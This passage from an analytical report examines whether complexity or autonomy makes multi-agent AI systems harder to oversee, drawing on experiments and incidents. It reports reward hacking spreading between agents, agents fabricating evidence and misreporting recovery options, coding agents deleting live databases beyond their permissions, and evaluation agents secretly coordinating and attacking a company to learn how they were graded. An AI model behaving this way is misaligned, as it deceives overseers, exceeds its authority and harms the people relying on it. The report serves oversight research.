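In a modular design, most of these pairs do not matter because each part passes only a few defined pieces of information to the next. A chain of eight steps has only seven handoffs, and an engineer can check them one at a time. If the order checker receives only an order number and an amount, a change in how the mail reader sorts the inbox can affect it only by changing one of those two values.

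Shared databases, tools and memory connect the pairs again. The supplier records already link the updater to two steps that are not its neighbours, which raises the number of directly connected pairs from seven to nine. If all eight agents also share a memory where they can leave notes for one another, all 28 pairs are connected. A shared tool can connect agents even if it carries no messages between them. For example, if every step uses a service that limits requests per minute, a burst of requests from the mail reader can delay the payment sender.

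Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The companies rarely connected agents on purpose, except to write software. But agents working for different employees could still affect one another indirectly, through shared documents, calendars and code. The report calls this "substrate coupling", and because of it a company can have a multi-agent system that nobody designed.

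Some links between agents run outside the company's software. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a hypothetical shop with three agents. One predicts a 300% rise in demand for old games consoles. Another orders enough consoles to meet that demand, assuming the price stays the same, while the third raises the price by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive. The ordering and pricing agents each do their own job and never exchange a message, but they affect each other through the customers.

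### Errors that stay in the records

An error in the supplier records can affect every later invoice from that supplier, whereas in the chain arithmetic each error affects only one invoice. Suppose the extractor misreads an account number once and the updater stores it. The supplier leaves the number off later invoices because the company already has it on file. If the supplier sends five invoices a day and complains about missing money after 30 days, that one misreading has caused 150 wrong payments. Replacing the extractor on the second day would not have prevented most of them.

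If errors arise at a steady rate, the average number of wrong records at any time is

new wrong records per day × days until someone corrects each one

If the extractor produces one wrong record a day and the company takes 30 days to correct each one, 30 records are wrong at any time. Correcting errors twice as fast would halve that total, as would making half as many. Even if the company fixes the extractor completely, the existing 30 wrong records remain until someone finds and corrects them.

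Retained errors are also harder to trace, because people notice the problem far from where it began. The supplier complains about a payment in April, and the log for that invoice shows that all eight steps worked correctly with the information they had. The mistake is in the log for another invoice, from March. To find it, an investigator has to know when the record changed and which invoice caused the change, but a company that keeps only the current account number has no such history. Staff then have to review every payment that used the record, which adds work that the daily number of invoices does not predict.

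Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event. When it asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents used more than one model.

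A complete log would probably have shown where that list came from. Reid and colleagues point out that in other cases there may be no decisive mistake, because several reasonable actions together caused the harm. In the games console example, an investigator could blame the order, the price rise or the lack of communication, and changing any of them might have prevented the loss.

### How recent frameworks classify these failures

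Several frameworks from 2025 and 2026 classify how groups of agents fail. Reid and colleagues separate **miscoordination**, in which agents misunderstand one another, from **propagation and contagion**, in which errors, false beliefs or private data spread between them. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* adds **strong coupling**, in which agents rely on one another so much that they amplify errors. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, which concerns how directly and quickly trouble spreads. The table applies these ideas to the invoice pipeline and lists two kinds of propagation separately.

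| Failure | What happens | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents interpret the same information differently | The extractor passes on "04/05" as the due date, and the drafter reads 4 May as 5 April |
| Cascading error | Later agents accept a mistake and build on it | A wrong account number enters the records and then the payments |
| False consensus | Agents agree on a wrong answer because they share a model or defer to one another | Three checkers built on one model approve the same wrong amount |
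| Strong coupling | Agents strengthen one another's errors by trusting them | The fraud scorer trusts the matcher, and the checker then trusts the low fraud score |

According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), another framework, MAST, sorts 1,642 records of agents at work into 14 kinds of failure in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites one breakdown in which design accounted for about 42% of failures and misalignment between agents for about 37%, which leaves about 21% for checking. These are shares of observed failures, so they don't show how often such systems fail, and they may differ for newer models.

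Inadequate checking is particularly dangerous in a fixed chain. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability even though its later stages had not checked whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. This was a single forecast, but the invoice approver could make the same mistake by assuming that each of the seven completed steps included a check.

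Discussion between agents doesn't necessarily correct their errors. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,211 failed debates between agents and found that teams using one model had fewer communication failures than mixed-model teams but more failures to recover from errors. Agents that use the same model may understand one another well but also share blind spots.

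These frameworks are more useful as checklists of possible failures than as evidence that complexity predicts oversight difficulty better than autonomy does. None compares how well the two ratings predict missed errors. Reid and colleagues organise their report by who governs the agents at each end of a link, rather than by complexity or autonomy. If a supplier starts using its own AI agent to answer the accounts department's questions, the company can no longer inspect or stop every agent that affects its payments, so the pipeline becomes harder to control even if the company has changed nothing.

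### When narrow steps make oversight easier

The company could avoid handoffs by giving the whole job to one agent, but that wouldn't necessarily make the work easier to oversee. A pipeline of narrow steps produces intermediate results that people or ordinary programs can check. For instance, an International Bank Account Number includes two check digits that reveal any single wrong digit. Where suppliers use these numbers, a few lines of code after the extractor could catch the misread digit before it reached the records. The code doesn't use a language model, so it can't fail in the same way as the extractor.

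Jin and colleagues found some evidence that narrow checks can help even when the same model carries them out. They reduced each disputed answer to one visible difference and had the model report what it saw without being told which answer was under test. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had previously accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. A company using such a check would need to send rejected cases to a person, which adds to the review work.

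Structured handoffs can also expose missing information. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on as ordinary text, the booking agent may assume the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and book a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the booking agent can see that the departure airport is blank and ask for it.

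As a rough comparison, suppose a single agent would get 95% of invoices right, leaving 100 wrong each day. Without checks, the eight-step pipeline does worse, with 154 wrong. Now suppose programs check the results of six steps and catch 90% of their errors, and staff correct every error caught. The number of wrong invoices falls to about 52. The pipeline becomes better than the single agent once the checks catch about 48% of the errors at those six steps. This assumes that any final check works equally well on both designs and that no error stays in the records.

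*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes going further by dividing work into small steps and having several agents reach a consensus on each. Suppose three independent agents vote at every step of the invoice pipeline, and each is right 99% of the time. A step then fails only when at least two agents are wrong, and about five invoices a day contain an error. If all three agents make half of their errors together, about 80 invoices a day contain one.

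Narrow steps also let the company limit what each agent may do. The extractor doesn't need permission to send money, and the payment sender doesn't need permission to edit supplier records. These limits restrict the damage an agent can do directly if it fails. Many companies already use designs like this. In the narrow customer-facing systems that Reid and colleagues describe, one agent often hands the complete request to another and then stops, so miscommunication between them is unlikely.

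Permissions protect much less if one agent can get another to act for it. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, and the invoice pipeline has a version of it. The extractor isn't allowed to edit supplier records, but the updater edits them whenever the extractor sends a new account number, so the extractor can in effect change a supplier's bank details. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action instead of trusting the agent that made the request.

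## Experiments on groups and chains of AI agents

The invoice pipeline's error rates are invented, but researchers have measured how errors spread in real teams of AI agents. The most useful experiments change how the agents are connected, or what they send each other, while keeping each agent's autonomy the same. If errors then become more common or harder to trace, a difference in autonomy cannot be the reason.

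### Cheating that spreads between teammates

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on **reward hacking**, in which an AI system gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The experiments used 20,111 agents from six commercial models, and Vaid fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to suit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent therefore had to fail the test or report it.

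Vaid changed what agents could see in a shared file of their teammates' code. In most versions, the file also marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it did not. Within each main comparison, the model, the problems, the rule against cheating, the tools and the limit of 20 tool calls stayed the same, so the agents had the same autonomy and only the information they received from others differed.

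Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures probably exaggerate the effect of linking agents. The team instructions said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, and when Vaid gave that sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Also, where the file contains teammates' real work, a problem that leads one agent to cheat probably leads the others to cheat too.

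Vaid avoided both problems by planting the contents of the file. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time when the file contained one accepted cheat, compared with 9% when it contained none. The shares were 58% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and 96% and 44% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect is still very large, so testing an agent alone can give a poor idea of how it will behave in a team.

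When Vaid presented the same cheating code as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. A single agent that can read its earlier work may therefore have much the same weakness as a team, and an assessor who counts only links between agents would miss it.

Cheating fell most of the way back to its usual rate when a fresh agent took over. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new file was empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

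In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read it cheated. A test that measured only how many errors the reviewer noticed would give this arrangement a nearly perfect score. Stopping an error may also require removing it from where other agents will find it, though Vaid did not test whether that would have helped here.

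Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

Vaid varied the arrangement of the links in only one part of this experiment. Some networks were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbours were also one another's neighbours, and others had shuffled links. Cheating reached 34% of agents in the shuffled networks and 26% in the clustered ones, but the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. It gives much better evidence that errors spread along links than that one arrangement is worse than another.

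On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, even though they were linked in the same way. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Links between agents make it possible for an error to spread, but the task and the model affect whether it does.

Other models and tasks may give a different ranking. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) also found that cheating could spread from agents built on small open models to agents built on stronger commercial ones, and could influence which agents received later work.

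Warnings could also spread along the links. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, only 20% of agents cheated if the file did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the file marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends getting warnings to the team before the system accepts any work. In the invoice pipeline, a clerk's doubts about a new account number would similarly be most useful before the updater stores it.

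### The same tasks with different team structures

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, changed the links themselves. In more than 29,000 runs, they gave teams of agents 100 tasks involving websites, software repair and office work, then lost, delayed or damaged some of the messages between agents. The teams had three structures:

- In the chain, a planner instructs a worker, and the worker's evidence goes through a verifier to an agent that makes the final decision.
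- The "flat" team is the same chain with one extra link, which sends the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent as well.
- In the hierarchy, a supervisor gives the worker its task, then checks the evidence and makes the decision.

When messages were faulty, the flat team succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the chain in 3.3% and the hierarchy in 3.2%. In matched runs, changing to the flat structure turned between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures into successes, while changing the language model did so for at most 4.5%. For this kind of fault, a team's structure mattered much more than which of the three tested models it used.

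But this result counts against rating complexity by the number of links. The extra link raised the team's cyclomatic complexity by one, yet it made the team far more robust because it carried an unaffected copy of the evidence. The advantage therefore appeared almost entirely when the fault occurred at the final handover of evidence. For earlier faults, the structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points, because the worker had no good evidence to send by either route.

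The same idea could apply to the invoice pipeline. Showing the approver the original invoice beside the payment would add a link, but it would also let the approver see that the account number has changed. An assessor should ask whether a link gives people an independent source of information or only passes on the system's own conclusions.

Zhou and colleagues also found that 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the final evidence never arrived. An overseer can easily notice that a message is absent, whereas an incomplete one may look normal. Some of these failures reflect strict scoring, though. In one run, the researchers counted a correct final answer as a failure because the required evidence was missing.

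*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same.

| Structure | How the agents work | Average success | Turns per task | Error amplification in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
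| Independent | Separately, with their answers joined at the end | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | By discussing the task with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | Under a lead agent that checks their work | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | Under a lead agent, with some discussion | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Amplification, in the last column, is an estimate, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. An amplification of 17.2 does not mean that the team made 17 times as many mistakes. The independent teams failed at 63.0% of tasks and the single agents at 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2. After accounting for other features of the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship between amplification and performance (p = .66).

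A team can do badly because it has too few links between agents or too many. The independent teams had the fewest links and the worst results, because no agent could correct another. The hybrid teams had the most links, and their rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, was 12.4%, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams and 3.2% for decentralised ones.

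The task often made more difference than the structure. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents at financial analysis, which agents can divide among themselves, but 50.3% worse in a planning game where each step depended on the one before. Under the fixed budget, each agent in a larger team also had less computing for its own reasoning, so a poor result could come from this shortage rather than from the links between agents.

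The number of turns is more useful for judging how hard oversight is. A hybrid team needed about six times as many turns as a single agent and succeeded slightly less often. The extra turns would mean much more work for a person who has to read the whole log.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single false claim through teams of agents with different structures. By the end, it had reached every agent in teams organised around a central one, 98% in teams where all agents talked to one another, and 92% in layered teams. The lowest share was 82%, in layered teams that also had sideways links. The structures differed more in how quickly the claim spread than in how widely, which matters when an overseer has limited time to act.

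Their mathematical model suggests a way to tell helpful links from dangerous ones. An error planted in one agent will at first grow if

β × ρ > δ

where β is the chance that an agent passes the error to a reader in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it. The third quantity, ρ, measures how strongly the links feed back into one another. (Mathematically, it is the largest eigenvalue of the table showing which agents read from which.)

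In a one-way chain, ρ is 0 because an error can pass all the way down but cannot return and spread again. The three backward links from the supplier-record updater raise the invoice pipeline's ρ to about 1.47, so an error would grow if β were more than about 68% of δ. The extra link in Zhou and colleagues' flat team runs forwards, so ρ stays at 0 even though cyclomatic complexity rises. An assessor could calculate both numbers. But the model assumes that every link is equally likely to pass on an error, and nobody has tested whether ρ predicts how many errors people miss.

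### How errors survive in long runs

The 95 failed runs in which Wang and colleagues found long gaps between errors and their symptoms also show how errors begin. In 42% of these runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, an agent invented something, such as a search result or a check it had never carried out.

The agents then kept using the faulty information in 74 of the 95 runs. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In another kind of failure, a manager gave its team a garbled version of the user's question, so the agents worked on the wrong task from the start.

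An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the faulty information. Typically, the team made a new plan based on the same false belief and got stuck again in a slightly different way. Restarting from an earlier point would not have removed the fault in 56 runs, because it was in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, and a restored agent would have followed it again.

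For each run, Wang and colleagues listed the safeguards that could have observed the error and acted on it.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
| A rule for stopping when the agents make no progress | 40% |
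| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |
| Automatic tests | 21% |

An AI model made these judgements by reading the logs. Nobody reran the teams with the safeguards in place, so the 33% for human review doesn't measure how many errors people would catch. The table is more useful for choosing which safeguards to test. In the invoice pipeline, for example, it would make sense to start with a judge that compares each payment with the original invoice.

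The study doesn't isolate the effect of complexity either. Unused evidence against the error appeared in 90% of runs of Magentic-One, a team of specialised agents under a lead agent, compared with 64% of runs of a system called CaptainAgent. But the Magentic-One runs were much longer and the two systems organised their work differently, and either difference could explain the gap.

### Finding the agent and the step responsible

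Researchers can measure how hard it is to diagnose a failure in a team of AI agents. They give a person or a model the log of a failed run and ask which agent was responsible and at which step the decisive error occurred. This tests only one part of oversight, because the investigator already knows that the run failed.

The first well-known benchmark of this kind was *Who&When* (2025), which used logs from 127 agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%, and that some methods did worse than chance. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) has since raised both scores using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5.

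*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, contains logs of 1,140 failed runs with an average of 156 steps, compared with about 22 in *Who&When*. The table gives the highest scores in these sources. In the LongRCA rows, the two scores come from different methods or models.

| Test | Right agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| *Who&When*, best method in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
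| *Who&When*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026 | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| LongRCA, all 1,140 runs | 54.2% | 24.1% |
| LongRCA, selection of 200 runs | 64.5% | 31.5% |

Models have become much better at this in a year, but they still usually fail to find the exact step in a long run. Even their scores for naming the responsible role are less impressive than they look, because always choosing the most common role in each group of LongRCA tasks would be right 40.3% of the time.

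People find it hard too. For LongRCA, 22 computer science students read the complete logs, with AI summaries to help them navigate. When two students examined the same run, they named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart. Agreement was higher in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), where three people experienced in debugging agent teams labelled a different set of failures. Their agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

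Some of this disagreement may be impossible to resolve. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites researchers who argue that a failure often has no single step to blame. The LongRCA team resolved disagreements through expert review and removed unclear cases, but a model that picks a different step from the official one may still have found a reasonable answer. An overseer may also need less precision than these tests require. Knowing that the error arose within a few steps of a change to the supplier records could be enough to stop the payments.

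*Who&When* has further problems. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of its 58 longer runs crashed when a content filter blocked the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark's labels attribute 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the lead agent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* also warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores, because a method may score well by guessing where errors usually occur. Luo and colleagues also gave the models the correct answer to each *Who&When* task, which an overseer of a working system seldom has.

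Longer logs seem harder to diagnose, but the evidence is mixed. Using Luo and colleagues' method, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the exact step of the error in 52.4% of the short *Who&When* runs, which average about nine steps, and 32.8% of the longer ones, which average 52, but the two groups also differ in their teams and tasks. Within LongRCA, all the tested methods did best on the shortest runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily as runs got longer. The number of steps after the error had no consistent effect on accuracy.

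Neither benchmark compares runs of equal length that differ in their number of links. The scores therefore show that diagnosing a team's failure is difficult, but not how much of the difficulty comes from complexity.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that good records of the links between steps make diagnosis easier. Their method works backwards from the final result, following handovers and details that appear in more than one step, such as a number or a file name. It then gives the model a shortened log. On LongRCA, one model found the exact step in 23.6% of runs this way, compared with 19.3% with the complete log. A company could help its investigators by recording which agent passed what to whom, instead of just keeping more text.

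### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied how much the agents could do without a person's approval. Vaid's planted files and Zhou and colleagues' matched runs come closest to isolating the effect of links, because the models and tasks stayed the same. They show that errors can spread very differently in two systems with equal autonomy, so an autonomy rating alone is not enough to predict this. They cannot show whether autonomy still matters once an assessor knows the links. They also had no human overseers, so they did not measure whether people can stop the errors.

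A better experiment would vary autonomy and complexity separately and have trained accounts staff oversee the result. The invoice pipeline could have four versions:

| | Separate records | Shared records |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval** | Updater's changes go to a file no other step reads; payment needs approval | Other steps read the updater's changes; payment needs approval |
| **Veto** | Updater's changes go to a file no other step reads; payment goes ahead unless someone objects | Other steps read the updater's changes; payment goes ahead unless someone objects |

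These are levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale. In every version, the payment would wait an hour and the staff would see the same kind of screen, so the veto would not also leave them less time. The updater would make the same number of changes in all four versions, so the logs would be equally long. The model, invoices and planted errors would also be the same.

Participants would have to identify what was wrong with a payment, and the researchers would also count the correct payments that participants held back. Counting only the wrong payments they stopped would not be enough, because under the approval rule someone who ignores the screen stops every payment. The test should last for weeks and include few errors, because people may become less attentive only after a long period without trouble.

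The table shows four possible results, with invented percentages of errors missed.

| Separate, approval | Separate, veto | Shared, approval | Shared, veto | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% | Links matter, and this change in autonomy adds nothing |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% | Autonomy matters, and these links add nothing |
| 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | Both matter, but links matter more |
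| 20% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Autonomy matters only when the records are shared |

The first result would support the claim that autonomy is redundant, but it would not show that autonomy makes oversight harder by creating links. To test that, the researchers would need one version in which more autonomous agents can choose which tools and records to connect to, and another that blocks those links.

If people miss 55% of errors at one level of autonomy and 40% at the other, the experiment would need about 86 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that each person faces six errors and that the correlation between any two of a person's results is 0.1. About 170 results at each level would be enough if they were all independent, but results from the same person are not. Testing whether autonomy matters more when the records are shared would take about four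 times as many people for an effect of the same size.

A first trial could use AI models in place of the staff, which would be cheaper and allow many more arrangements of links. But models don't get bored or busy the way people do, so such a trial could easily miss the effects of autonomy that human-factors researchers worry about most. Approval and veto are also only one level of autonomy apart. If they proved equally hard to oversee, we would still learn little about overseeing an agent that works alone for a day, so a later experiment should compare levels further apart.

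## When autonomy itself makes oversight harder

Many people worry most about agents that work alone for a day or more. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Mitchell and colleagues, still provides the general argument for treating autonomy as the most important factor, which is that risk rises as people give up control. When a company leaves a decision to an agent, nobody checks it before it takes effect.

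In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues gave more specific reasons. Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand. Testing before release will therefore miss some failures, and people have to supervise agents as they work. But even a simple question, such as why an agent changed its plan, can be impossible to answer in practice. People who stop doing a job also lose the skills to judge how well a machine does it, which Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation.

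Complexity cannot easily explain this loss of skill. A clerk who used to process invoices by hand but spends two years only approving payments may get worse at spotting a false invoice, even if the pipeline stays the same. However, much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it doesn't show how quickly people who oversee agents lose their skills.

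Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, start from "meaningful human control", an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons that requires people to understand a system's decisions and be able to correct them effectively. They argue that direct supervision fails as systems become more autonomous, because the systems act faster than people can react and make decisions that people struggle to understand. But these two problems resemble tight coupling and interactive complexity, respectively. Knight Capital's order router was too fast and too obscure for its staff to supervise effectively, even though it had very little discretion.

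### Deleted databases

A single agent can do serious harm without being part of a complicated pipeline. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent changes. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, but he recovered it anyway. The Stack pointed out that, according to Replit's documentation, a rollback also reverses database changes.

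The freeze evidently did not stop the agent from acting. An assessor who relied on Lemkin's instructions would have rated the agent level 5 on the ten-level scale, because it needed approval for any change, but one who tested what it could do would have rated it level 7 or higher. Replit's chief executive announced three remedies. Separating test databases from live ones and improving rollback changed the system's links and slack, while a planning-only mode reduced the agent's autonomy.

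When Lemkin asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had panicked. Its answer is poor evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to why it acted.

A case with a better technical record came in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway, which hosted the database, published an account by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. It used the token to delete the database, although nobody had told it to delete anything.

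Three conditions made this possible, and changing any of them would probably have prevented or reduced the damage.

| Condition | What happened | A possible change | Effect on the autonomy rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | The agent chose to delete the data | Require a person's approval for every deletion | Lowers it |
| Permission | The token gave access to everything in the account | Limit the token to one project or test environment | None |
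| Tight coupling | The deletion took effect immediately | Hold every deletion for 48 hours | None |

The agent made the error because it had discretion over what to do, and its permissions let it reach the live database. Oversight was difficult mainly because the system was tightly coupled. The deletion took nine seconds, which is too little time for anyone to notice, understand and stop it. Railway already held deletions for 48 hours when customers made them on its website, but not when programs requested them. It has since extended the delay to programs, which gives people two days to notice such an error without making the agent less autonomous.

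TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane also blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Crane and Railway both had an interest in how others explained the loss. They disagree about whether the deletion destroyed the backups or only made them look unavailable, but agree that the token was too powerful and the deletion had no delay.

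In another case from early 2026, more autonomy might have helped. Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to move a website when the agent erased the live systems of a separate course site. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the software unable to tell real systems from duplicates. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the agent had advised Grigorev not to put both sites on the same infrastructure. He did so anyway, creating a dangerous link between them.

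The owners recovered their data in all three cases. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a first-hand account of the third, explains how the database was restored. Although a 30-hour outage cannot be undone, the recoveries make these cases better evidence that agents can act too quickly for anyone to stop them than evidence of permanent damage.

The PocketOS case still shows a weakness in rating complexity from a diagram. A fixed program uses only the connections its author wrote into it, whereas an agent can use any connection it finds. A diagram of the agent's task drawn before the accident would probably have left out a token in an unrelated file. To rate an agent's complexity properly, an assessor has to include everything the agent could reach, which matters more as the agent gets more freedom.

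### Long stretches of unreviewed work

Agents can now complete much longer pieces of work between reviews. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They used each model's **time horizon**, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. In November 2026, the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

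The 27 hours is human working time, not the agent's running time, and it doesn't apply to every kind of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. The human times are for someone new to the project, so an employee who knows it well might finish sooner.

The exact figure is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's method and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the new figure, that would mean a range of about 12 to 62 hours. The growth rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon currently doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year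 if it continued.

Companies may give agents much shorter tasks in practice. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from the models' general capability scores. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, but it gives good reason not to assume that agents already do 27-hour tasks unsupervised in ordinary work.

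Longer tasks still create a problem for reviewers. If a company gave agents tasks at the edge of their time horizon, about half the results would be wrong, and reviewers would have to find them. The coding agent's reviewer can spend a week checking a day's work, but if the agent finishes a new task every working day, the company needs five reviewers to keep up. Isolating the changes doesn't reduce the hours of review needed.

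One agent's long run can also be as hard to reconstruct as the work of many connected agents, because its later steps depend on what the earlier ones left behind. Suppose that at step 40 the coding agent changes how a program rounds prices, and at step 310 it edits the test that would have exposed the mistake. The reviewer has to connect two changes made hours apart. A run of 400 steps has

400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800

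pairs of steps in which the earlier one could affect the later one. Most of these pairs have nothing to do with each other, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones matter.

If a person checked the work and corrected any errors after every 50 steps, each of the eight sections would have 1,225 pairs of steps, or 9,800 in all. This would cut the number of possible hidden interactions by almost 90%. In this example, autonomy makes oversight harder by creating complexity between steps, even with only one agent.

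The comparison with a team of agents has limits. A single agent usually leaves one chronological log, whereas a team may leave several that overlap. The LongRCA tests also gave only mixed evidence that longer runs are harder to diagnose. A reviewer may be able to restore a coding agent's isolated copy to an earlier version and rerun the tests.

The usual autonomy scales do not measure this problem well. On the ten-level scale, an agent that reports after a minute of work and one that reports after a day can both be at level 7. An assessor who thinks the difficulty of oversight depends on autonomy should also record how much work the agent can do before a person reviews it.

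### Links that nobody designed

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By mistake, some of their tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the evaluation graded them.

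The agents also divided up work. While it was active, one agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and others passed on parts of theirs. METR judged that the group reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long time.

This is the best evidence that autonomy can create complexity. The intended design had no links between the agents. Once they shared a message board, any of the 1,200 agents could affect any other, creating 719,400 possible links. An assessor who had rated the evaluation from its design would have recorded none of them.

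A more careful assessment might have found the danger. All the agents installed software through the same internal service, which METR understood was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. An assessor who listed the shared parts could have identified this common-mode connection and asked whether one agent could use it to reach another. But 1,200 fixed programs using the same service would not have set up a message board. The agents set one up because the service made communication possible and they were free to look for new ways to complete their tasks.

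The incident does not show how often this happens, because the agents were working on hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and one of the models was unusually persistent. OpenAI has since described agents using unauthorised message boards during training from May onwards, but METR did not investigate the cases before July.

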